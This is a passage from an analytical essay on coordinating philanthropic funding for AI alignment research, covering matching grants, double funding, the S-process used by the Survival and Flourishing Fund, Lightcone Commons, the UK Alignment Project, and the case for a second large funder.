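| Donations EA Funds expected over six months | $720,000 | $402,000 |
| Donations needed to claim the whole match | $1.75 million | $1.75 million |
| Match claimed by 21 December 2023 | $3.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Donations this implies | At least $1.75 million | About $650,000 |

Both funds beat the forecast in under five months, and the Long-Term Future Fund more than doubled it. The match may have helped, but there was no comparison group, EA Funds was also campaigning for donations, and the period included part of December.

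The EA Infrastructure Fund never caught up, and it still had about $2 million to claim in mid-January, according to *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* (Tom, 2024). *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (Zhang, 2024) put the fund's donations and matching money together at $3.2 million over about nine months. Open Philanthropy can have supplied at most about $2.1 million of that, even if it matched every donation. It had offered both funds the same amount, but small donors preferred one of them, so that fund drew more of the matching money. GiveWell had seen this influence of small donors as a disadvantage of matching, but here it was the purpose of the match.

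The match did not produce a lasting independent funder. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers thought other work was a better use of their time, and that their host's legal constraints made some of their favourite grants difficult. Six months of extra money could not have fixed either problem.

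The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets applicants choose a matching grant's rate and deadline, and how much to take as an ordinary grant first, according to its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. In the fund's example, an organisation asks for $35,000 outright and a two-for-one match on up to $50,000 of donations. If the fund awards $100,000, the organisation gets $35,000 immediately and must raise $32,500 to claim the other $65,000. Applicants who accept such terms get extra weight in the fund's calculations. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $9.7 million in matching pledges out of $34.3 million recommended, or about 28%.

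These pledges cover gifts that arrive after the announcement, even if the donors had already planned them or don't know about the match, so some of the matching money will reward donations that would have come anyway. Matches can also overlap. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches, and a grantee's limit on Coefficient's share of its funding can have the same effect. Suppose a grantee has a one-for-one pledge from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, chooses not to have Coefficient's grants matched, and accepts at most half of its income from Coefficient. A small donor's $1 then brings $1 from the pledge and lets the grantee accept another $2 from Coefficient, so all three funders could report that their money attracted the rest.

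### What funders can tell each other

A rule for sharing costs is of little use if funders don't know what the others have looked at. Hoffman had heard of people who avoided investigating a promising group for fear of interfering with Open Philanthropy. Hoffman proposed a public list showing whether each evaluation was finished, under way, abandoned or not planned, with the reason for any refusal. Karnofsky declined because grantees might count on money that never came and a hasty entry could cause controversy. Karnofsky suggested that people ask privately instead, but Open Philanthropy staff don't always reply. One person who kept a record up to April 2024 had received replies to 22 of 42 enquiries to them.

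Donors can also become too confident in a project when a fund that rejected it doesn't tell them. Several donors told a Long-Term Future Fund manager that they had supported projects because they were sure the fund would do so, but more slowly. The fund had already rejected some of those projects.

A grantmaker usually can't publish its reasons for a decision, which may include confidential information or concerns about someone's conduct. But it can tell other funders privately whether it refused an application, postponed it or never read it. It can also pass on information they couldn't easily discover, such as the results of an earlier grant for unpublished work, or a specialist's opinion that a supposedly new method is standard. It should hold back its opinion of work that anyone can read, so that other funders judge that work independently.

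The Long-Term Future Fund and one Open Philanthropy team exchanged information in this way for about a year, but concerns about data protection and confidentiality prevented this for most applications. The simplest remedy is to ask applicants for permission on the form. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it sent Lightcone Commons almost all of the applications for which it had that permission. Checks also take time. A grantmaker at Manifund thought they were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 and had made them for 2 of about 20 grants.

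### When two funders pay for the same thing

*Double funding* happens when two funders pay for the same costs without knowing it. If the second funder finds out, it may deduct the whole first grant from its own. One AI safety group was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy around the start of 2023 when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then approved the group's lower budget minus $200,000. The group gained nothing from the earlier grant, and Open Philanthropy had $200,000 more for its own priorities.

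The first public account of this case said that Open Philanthropy had gone back on a promise, but its author withdrew the charge because Open Philanthropy had not yet approved the grant. The group later regretted not making clear that it could have spent the first grant on something else. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, once had a grant reduced in a similar way and found it reasonable, since both grants were for the same months of salary. Nanda also noted that extra money can make a project worse if it leads people to expand too fast.

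A fairer solution is to share the saving. Suppose a project needs $600,000, one funder has given it $200,000, and a second would have paid the full cost alone. If the second pays $400,000, it keeps the whole $200,000 saving. It could instead pay $500,000 and let the first funder take back $100,000. If the project can use more than $600,000, the first funder can leave its money there and choose what the extra $100,000 pays for.

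The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps this kind of account within its own programme by deducting its fast grants from later awards. In 2025 the fast grants exceeded the later awards by $0.59 million, less than 2% of the money it expected to distribute. Separate funders could keep a similar account for the groups they both support.

### Choosing a rule

Two large funders should talk before either commits its money, and each should then pay its share of the total it wants. Equal shares are simplest if their budgets are similar; otherwise they can pay in proportion to their giving. Coefficient would then pay 74% of a cost it shared with Longview, based on Manifund's estimates for 2026. Funders should fix the percentages for several years, since a funder has less reason to expand if its share rises each time it does.

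When there is one large funder and many small ones, splitting is the best default. The large funder should announce its share before the others give, state it in dollars if the gap is likely to carry over, and fully fund anything that would be lost if donations fell short. Suppose a foundation sees $30 million in funding gaps in agent foundations, including $10 million for researchers who would otherwise leave the field. Under the 2015 rule, it would give $15 million, starting with those researchers. Matching is better only if the foundation wants small donors to decide where its money goes.

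Some companies and governments won't negotiate. If such a funder also ignores what others spend, splitting the cost has no advantage. Suppose a framing needs $10 million and a government programme gives it $3 million under fixed rules. A foundation that pays only half of the $10 million leaves $2 million unfilled and improves nobody's incentives, so it should pay the remaining $7 million. It should also be ready for the programme to end. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* notes that programmes like those of UK AISI and OpenAI are frequently short-lived and often have large minimum grants, which leaves small projects to other funders even while the programmes last.

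The advice changes if the agency does take others' spending into account. DARPA cut its funding for university computer science partly in response to company funding, and a foundation that fills every gap such an agency leaves makes the next cut easier to justify. The foundation should instead announce the fixed share it will fund before the agency sets its budget, and accept that part of the gap may remain unfunded.

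## Pooling decisions or keeping them independent

Funders who split a funding gap still judge every project themselves. They can also pool their judgement, either by sharing the people who assess applications or by letting one fund choose all the grants. Pooling saves work and prevents double funding, but it can leave the field with only one opinion about what deserves money. How much disagreement remains depends on how the pool uses opinions to choose grants.

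### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits a temporary panel of *recommenders* for each funding round. They use a method called the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant they have an opinion about. The curve shows how much good they expect the first dollars to do and how the value of each further dollar falls as the applicant's total rises. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time moving a little of that person's share of the budget to the applicant whose next dollar they value most, counting what the others have already given. The recommenders look at the result, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

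The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much it values letting that recommender direct the first million dollars, the second million and so on. These curves determine the recommenders' budgets.

Suppose Ruth and Sam each direct $300,000. The table shows the value they put on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| | Interpretability group | Scalable oversight group | Agent foundations group |
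|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10, 8, 6 | 9, 7, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sam | 6, 4, 3 | 7, 5, 3 | 10, 8, 6 |

Ruth first funds interpretability (10), and Sam funds agent foundations (10). Ruth then funds scalable oversight (9), and Sam adds to agent foundations (8). Ruth puts her last $100,000 into interpretability (8). Sam puts the same amount into agent foundations (6), because scalable oversight already has its first $100,000 and Sam values the second at only 5. Interpretability ends with $200,000, scalable oversight with $100,000 and agent foundations with $300,000.

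Agent foundations gets half the money even though Ruth thinks it is worthless. It would have got $100,000 if the algorithm had averaged the two recommenders' curves, and nothing if both had to approve every grant. Averaging gives a lone supporter less influence on a larger panel. If one of twelve recommenders gives a score of 10 and the rest give zero, the average is less than 1.

The process also fills gaps automatically. If no one else had been giving, Sam would have put $100,000 into scalable oversight, but Ruth had already paid for it. Ruth could exploit this by pretending to think scalable oversight is worthless. Sam would then pay for it, and Ruth's whole $300,000 would go to interpretability. By Ruth's true values, the result would rise from 27 to 33. This is free riding again, and the algorithm doesn't prevent it. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has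 served on four of the fund's panels, concedes that people can game the system somewhat but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. Recommenders read each other's notes, and a funder who notices a false curve can cut the budget of the recommender who submitted it.

### What one supporter can achieve

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a Main Track of six recommenders and two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with three each. It also had an artificial recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's. The fund lists how much each track contributed to each award.

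| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

The first two groups got at least 97% of their money from the Freedom Track, while FAR.AI got most of its money from the panel's average. So a group can get over $1 million without any of it coming from the average. We can't tell from these figures how many of the three Freedom recommenders were enthusiastic.

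Most of that money, about $1.39 million of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's award and $994,000 of PIBBSS's, was pledged only to match other people's donations. Both groups therefore still had to find other donors, even with a champion on the panel.

Agent foundations received less in total, but its support was broader. Six recipients work in or near the field: the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Eisenstat Research Program, CORAL, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. By a rough count, they received $1.7 million, or 5% of the round. All six got money from the Main track, the Freedom track and the average, so funding for this minority framing did not depend on a single enthusiast.

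A framing that depends on a lone champion among the fund's recommenders is in a weaker position the following year. According to a reply from the fund's organisers to a critic, 3 to 6 of a typical panel's 6 to 12 recommenders have served before, so the champion has only about an even chance of returning. Other funders therefore can't rely on such a grant as their hedge unless the funder itself has become convinced of the framing.

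### What the funder decides, and conflicts of interest

The funder's trust in each recommender affects the allocation as much as the recommenders' opinions do. In the example, if the funder had let Ruth direct $400,000 and Sam $200,000, each group would have got $200,000. In 2025 the fund expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to distribute $2–4 million each, but the Freedom recommenders directed $14 million and the Fairness recommenders $1.8 million. This happened because Tallinn gave the two tracks' advice very different weights.

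Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts or ignore the process. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at MIT before the round had finished, and the final recommendation was only $223,000. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they dislike, but they can't block it.

Conflicts of interest are common because the people who know the field best work in it. Two of the Main Track's recommenders in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Recommenders can recuse themselves by assigning no value to their own organisation, so that none of the budget they direct goes to it. The Main Track supplied only 3% of the institute's award, which is consistent with this. A funder that averages recommenders' valuations should exclude the conflicted person's, because counting it as zero would penalise the applicant for having a connection to the panel.

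Standing aside doesn't remove subtler conflicts of interest. A recommender could mark down a rival's project, or favour a colleague's in the hope of a favour later. The main protection is that the other recommenders can challenge the curves in front of the funder. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the software, considers this open criticism one of the method's main advantages. Habryka thinks a foundation's staff share a reputation and so tend to avoid disagreeing in front of the person whose money they spend.

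### How well a temporary panel can judge

The fund asks each recommender for about 30 hours of work. In 2026 it asked them to skim about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, and to form an opinion on at least 50. At 30 hours each, the main round's twelve recommenders would have spent 360 hours on a round that Manifund says ended at about $63 million, or one hour for every $175,000. Recommenders do work longer than that. Mowshowitz, who has sometimes spent several times the official hours, still felt badly short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications.

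*SFF is very suboptimal*, by another of the 2026 recommenders, criticizes faulty software, a five-month wait for decisions and panel members who misunderstood their own curves. One experienced recommender's curves gave no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, and the recommender changed them after the critic objected. The critic also thought that recommenders paid too little attention to whether Good Ventures would have covered a grant anyway. That is a serious fault in a process meant to find the best use of the next dollar. Even so, the critic guessed that the fund's grants do over half as much good as a better system could do with the same money.

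The organisers disputed some of the details, saying that recommenders did divide the applications among themselves and that the fund's speculation grants, which trusted advisers approve without waiting for the panel, had totalled over $8 million in April and May. Another recommender from the same round agreed with the criticisms.

Some weaknesses would remain even with perfect software. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by the same critic, points out that a foundation can act in private, promise future support, attach conditions to a grant and make one person responsible for following each grantee. One commenter added that a recommender hired for three months can't spend half a year finding someone to run a project they think should exist. Panels are therefore better at choosing among existing groups than at creating new ones, and many gaps in alignment have no group to fund.

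A panel's curves are still useful after the round. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how the Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm would have allocated another $5 million or another $15 million. METR, which tests AI models, would have received $220,000 of the $5 million or $1.21 million of the $15 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had just been awarded more than METR, would have received only $30,000 or $160,000. Outside donors can use these results to see where the panel thought more money would still do good, which the original awards don't show.

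### Several funders in one round

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute took part in the fund's S-process alongside Tallinn, and the two weighted the recommenders differently. They gave similar amounts to the research group AI Impacts, but the Oxford China Policy Lab got $252,000 from the institute and less than $14,000 from Tallinn.

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026, opens the method to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Funders rank projects, evaluators or both in the order they would fund them. When several want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets, but only up to the amount they all want. Suppose a funder with $8 million wants a project to receive $100,000, and a funder with $2 million wants it to receive $150,000. The larger funder pays $80,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller funder pays the other $20,000 and all of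 the last $50,000. Funders can therefore support an unusual project without the others' agreement, but they have to use their own money.

According to Lightcone Commons, funders see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing anything. If one funder changes a budget or ranking at the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves. This removes much of the advantage of waiting to see what others do, although a funder can still hide its interest in a project from the start. After approval, a funder that fails to pay within two months can't take part again.

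Evaluators get 2% of the money they direct and the platform charges 3%, so a $20 million round costs about $1 million in fees. The 2% pays evaluators for their time but also rewards them for telling funders what they want to hear. Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. For urgent cases, a funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 the round awards to the project goes back into the budget.

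The tentative list of funders for the first round totaled about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million, so two people who already funded much of the field accounted for over 60% of the pool. The evaluators also overlap with existing panels: Soares and Mowshowitz both served in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The platform makes it easier for new funders to take part, but so far it has increased coordination more than independence.

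By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had settled its first round and published the grants. It is too early to know whether these grants are better than those the participants would have made separately. A better early test will be whether funders from outside the original group join and bring their own evaluators. Themed funds can also attract applicants whom the main call would miss. For example, Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund whose applications also enter the platform's standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

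### The Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project pools money differently, because its members share one selection process. It has sixteen members, including government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, four technology companies, and several philanthropic and investment funds. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new members and contributions raised this to £27 million by February 2026. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed C$1 million (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

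AISI staff first scored the 800 or so applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team strength. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, which was about one in thirteen of all applicants and more than half of the shortlist. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

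The projects that the members have described in detail are mostly theoretical:

| Field | Project |
|---|---|
| Economics | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems, and the effects of letting them remember or forget |
| Game theory | Safety guarantees for several AI agents working together |
| Statistics | Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch |
| Statistics | Whether further training can reliably correct a misaligned model |
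| Physics | Training methods whose results are easier to predict |
| Physics | Simulated particle data for testing theories of how models learn |
| AI design | LawZero's "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them |

These seven may not represent all 60, but they differ a lot from what the field's usual funders support. An economist at Yale is unlikely to apply to a small fund run by alignment researchers. The Project brought in new people because a government and well-known companies backed it, and because it could offer advice from AISI's researchers and computing as well as money.

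The Project's selection method probably gives minority framings less chance of funding than the S-process does. A proposal had to satisfy the first assessors, the expert reviewers and the board, so one enthusiastic reviewer may not have been enough to get it funded. The Project's breadth came from inviting many disciplines to apply. A funder can't count on the Project to support an agenda that most reviewers think is hopeless.

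The Project also shows how a pool can fail. In February, AISI said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grants. That one decision closed a route that sixteen organisations were using. The four Canadian projects each have C$165,000 for one year, with only a possibility of a second. A foundation that left theoretical work to the Project should now find out which of the 60 teams will run out of money in 2027.

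### Managed funds and grantees with several funders

In a managed fund, donors let one team choose the grants. Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 184 grants in 2025, and Longview runs a Frontier AI Fund. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which concentrates on urgent gaps, has raised about $30 million from several donors over three years. Pooling suits a donor who agrees with the managers and has no time to study applications. But it adds no new opinion to the field, because an extra $10 million goes to whatever the managers would have funded next anyway. A donation also achieves little quickly if the managers are short of staff rather than money.

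A grantee can instead assemble its own group of funders. In 2025 FAR.AI obtained commitments of over $30 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters and argues that having several helps FAR.AI stay independent and survive changes in funding. Each funder assesses FAR.AI separately and remains free to disagree with the others, but FAR.AI has to do the coordinating.

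An organization with many funders can still depend on one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's award of $919,000 was about 3% of FAR.AI's total funding, and $719,000 of it was a matching pledge. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund, another of FAR.AI's funders, had only a little over $10 million for all its grantees. So Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences probably provided most of the money, and FAR.AI would be in trouble if the larger of them left. It is still better protected than Redwood Research, which runs on a single $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

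### Whether the field needs a second Coefficient Giving

In July 2026 Jack Lewars argued that two funders of Coefficient Giving's size would be better than one twice as big. Lewars runs Ultra Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and manages a small global health fund, which he hopes to grow from $3 million a year to $50 million or more. Donors who spread their money need more advice and more funds, so Lewars acknowledges having something to gain and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly.

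Lewars compares Coefficient to the only buyer in a market. The number of other funders matters less than whether any of them could replace Coefficient if it left, and for many grantees none could. Whether an organisation survives can then depend on one programme officer's uncertain judgement. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea, which suggests that its opinions also influence plans it never sees.

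A second large funder would make grantees less likely to lose all their money at once, though it would change their average loss less. Suppose a funder has a 10% chance of dropping a grantee in a given year. With one funder, the grantee has a 10% chance of losing everything. With two funders that each pay half and decide independently, it has a 1% chance of losing everything and an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is 10% of its budget either way. But a research team that loses half its money can keep its best people while it looks for more, which a team that loses everything usually can't do.

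Lewars also argues that blind spots last longer inside one organisation, because colleagues who share an office and a strategy correct each other less than rivals do. This argument is persuasive for alignment, given that Coefficient has admitted it was slow to see the growing value of technical safety research. Suppose one funder has a 30% chance of recognising a good but unusual project. Adding a second, fully independent funder with the same 30% chance raises the chance that at least one of them recognises it to 51%. If the second funder copies the first half the time, the chance is about 40%. The chance might be closer to 40% than 51% if the second funder is a new foundation staffed by Coefficient's former employees.

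The third danger is scandal. FTX's charitable fund was a fairly small part of the field when it collapsed, and Lewars thinks the field now relies far more heavily on Coefficient's reputation and assets. A second funder would make the field less dependent on Coefficient's reputation, but would protect it less against a fall in Coefficient's assets if its own money came from AI shares.

Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient and GiveWell together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025, so their limit for 2026 would be $2.8 billion. Lewars expects new AI wealth to bring $37 billion or more for charity. Since then, Coefficient's giving has grown at close to the doubling rate overall and faster than that in AI.

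For alignment, this last argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose, as before, that alignment gets $144 million a year from Anthropic's fund, its employees and the company match. Coefficient's AI giving grew by four times that amount in 2026. Existing funders would struggle only if alignment's share were several times larger, or if most of the money arrived at once.

The strongest objection is that a new funder may take its grantmakers from existing funders. If it hires someone who would have directed $30 million a year at Coefficient, the field gains an independent opinion but no grantmaking capacity, and Coefficient's grantees lose the person who knew them. Hiring from outside the field avoids this, and Lewars notes that about 260,000 aid workers have recently lost their jobs. Many of them know how to assess an organisation, but few could tell whether an interpretability method is new.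 Lewars accepts that inexperienced foundations would make worse grants at first.

Two funders also duplicate work, since each has to investigate the same applicants and check that the other isn't already paying. And the more funders decide independently, the more likely it is that one of them backs a harmful project. With the 10% chance of error used earlier, a second funder raises that risk from 10% to 19%. Lewars replies that there is only enough money for about fifteen large funders and that they could compare notes. They would have to, because fifteen funders deciding independently would have a 79% chance of making at least one such mistake. A handful of funders that share their concerns about risky projects would keep most of the benefit of variety.

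The case for a second large funder is good for ordinary research grants, where a mistake only wastes money, but it depends heavily on who runs the new organisation. A second funder that hired from the same circle and held the same shares as the first would add costs but little protection.

### What a new large donor should ask

A donor with $100 million a year for alignment could give it to an existing funder, join a pool or start an organisation. The donor should first ask Coefficient, Longview and one or two others what they would do with the next $100 million, and when. If they can name good grants they would make this year, a new organisation would have to make better grants than these, after spending a year or two hiring. If they would need to hire staff before they could spend the money, giving it to them achieves little for now.

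The donor should then list the grants it would make that Coefficient has refused, and find out why Coefficient refused them. A donor who can't name any has little use for a separate organisation, except to protect grantees from relying on one funder. It can do that more cheaply by paying half the budgets of several groups that Coefficient already supports, if Coefficient agrees to spend what it saves on something else.

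A donor giving $100 million a year would need only two or three staff at the field's present ratio of $30–60 million for each full-time grantmaker. But that ratio reflects a shortage of grantmakers, and a careful donor would want more than three. The donor should also consider who would lead the staff and what that person would otherwise be doing. If they would be running grants at Coefficient, the donor should weigh the loss to Coefficient against the benefit of hiring them.

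A donor can use a small contribution to a pool to learn which evaluators to trust. Habryka estimates that a funder without a trusted evaluator needs about 10 hours a round to choose evaluators, and about 50 to choose projects directly. Lightcone Commons expects to announce its second round in late January 2027, before most Anthropic employees can sell their shares. A donor could put in $1 million, follow two evaluators who disagree, and see a year later whose grants turned out better. The standard 5% fee on the whole $100 million would be $5 million a year, though the platform charges large funders less. Since $5 million would pay for a small staff, the donor should compare the fee with the cost of hiring one before committing the full amount.

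The size and kind of grants also matter. An organisation built to assess $50 million proposals will handle $100,000 ones slowly, and a panel can't spend six months recruiting a founder. Lewars suggests that anyone with over $100 million to give should consider creating something new with at least part of it, preferably with other donors, and otherwise help expand funds that already distribute $10 million or more a year. Expanding an existing fund is underrated, because the fund already has staff and a record the donor can check.

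Whatever arrangement the donor chooses, it should ask how much notice grantees would get if it left, say, after three years, and whether anyone else would know them well enough to take over their funding. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares should sell enough at the start to cover the grants it has promised.
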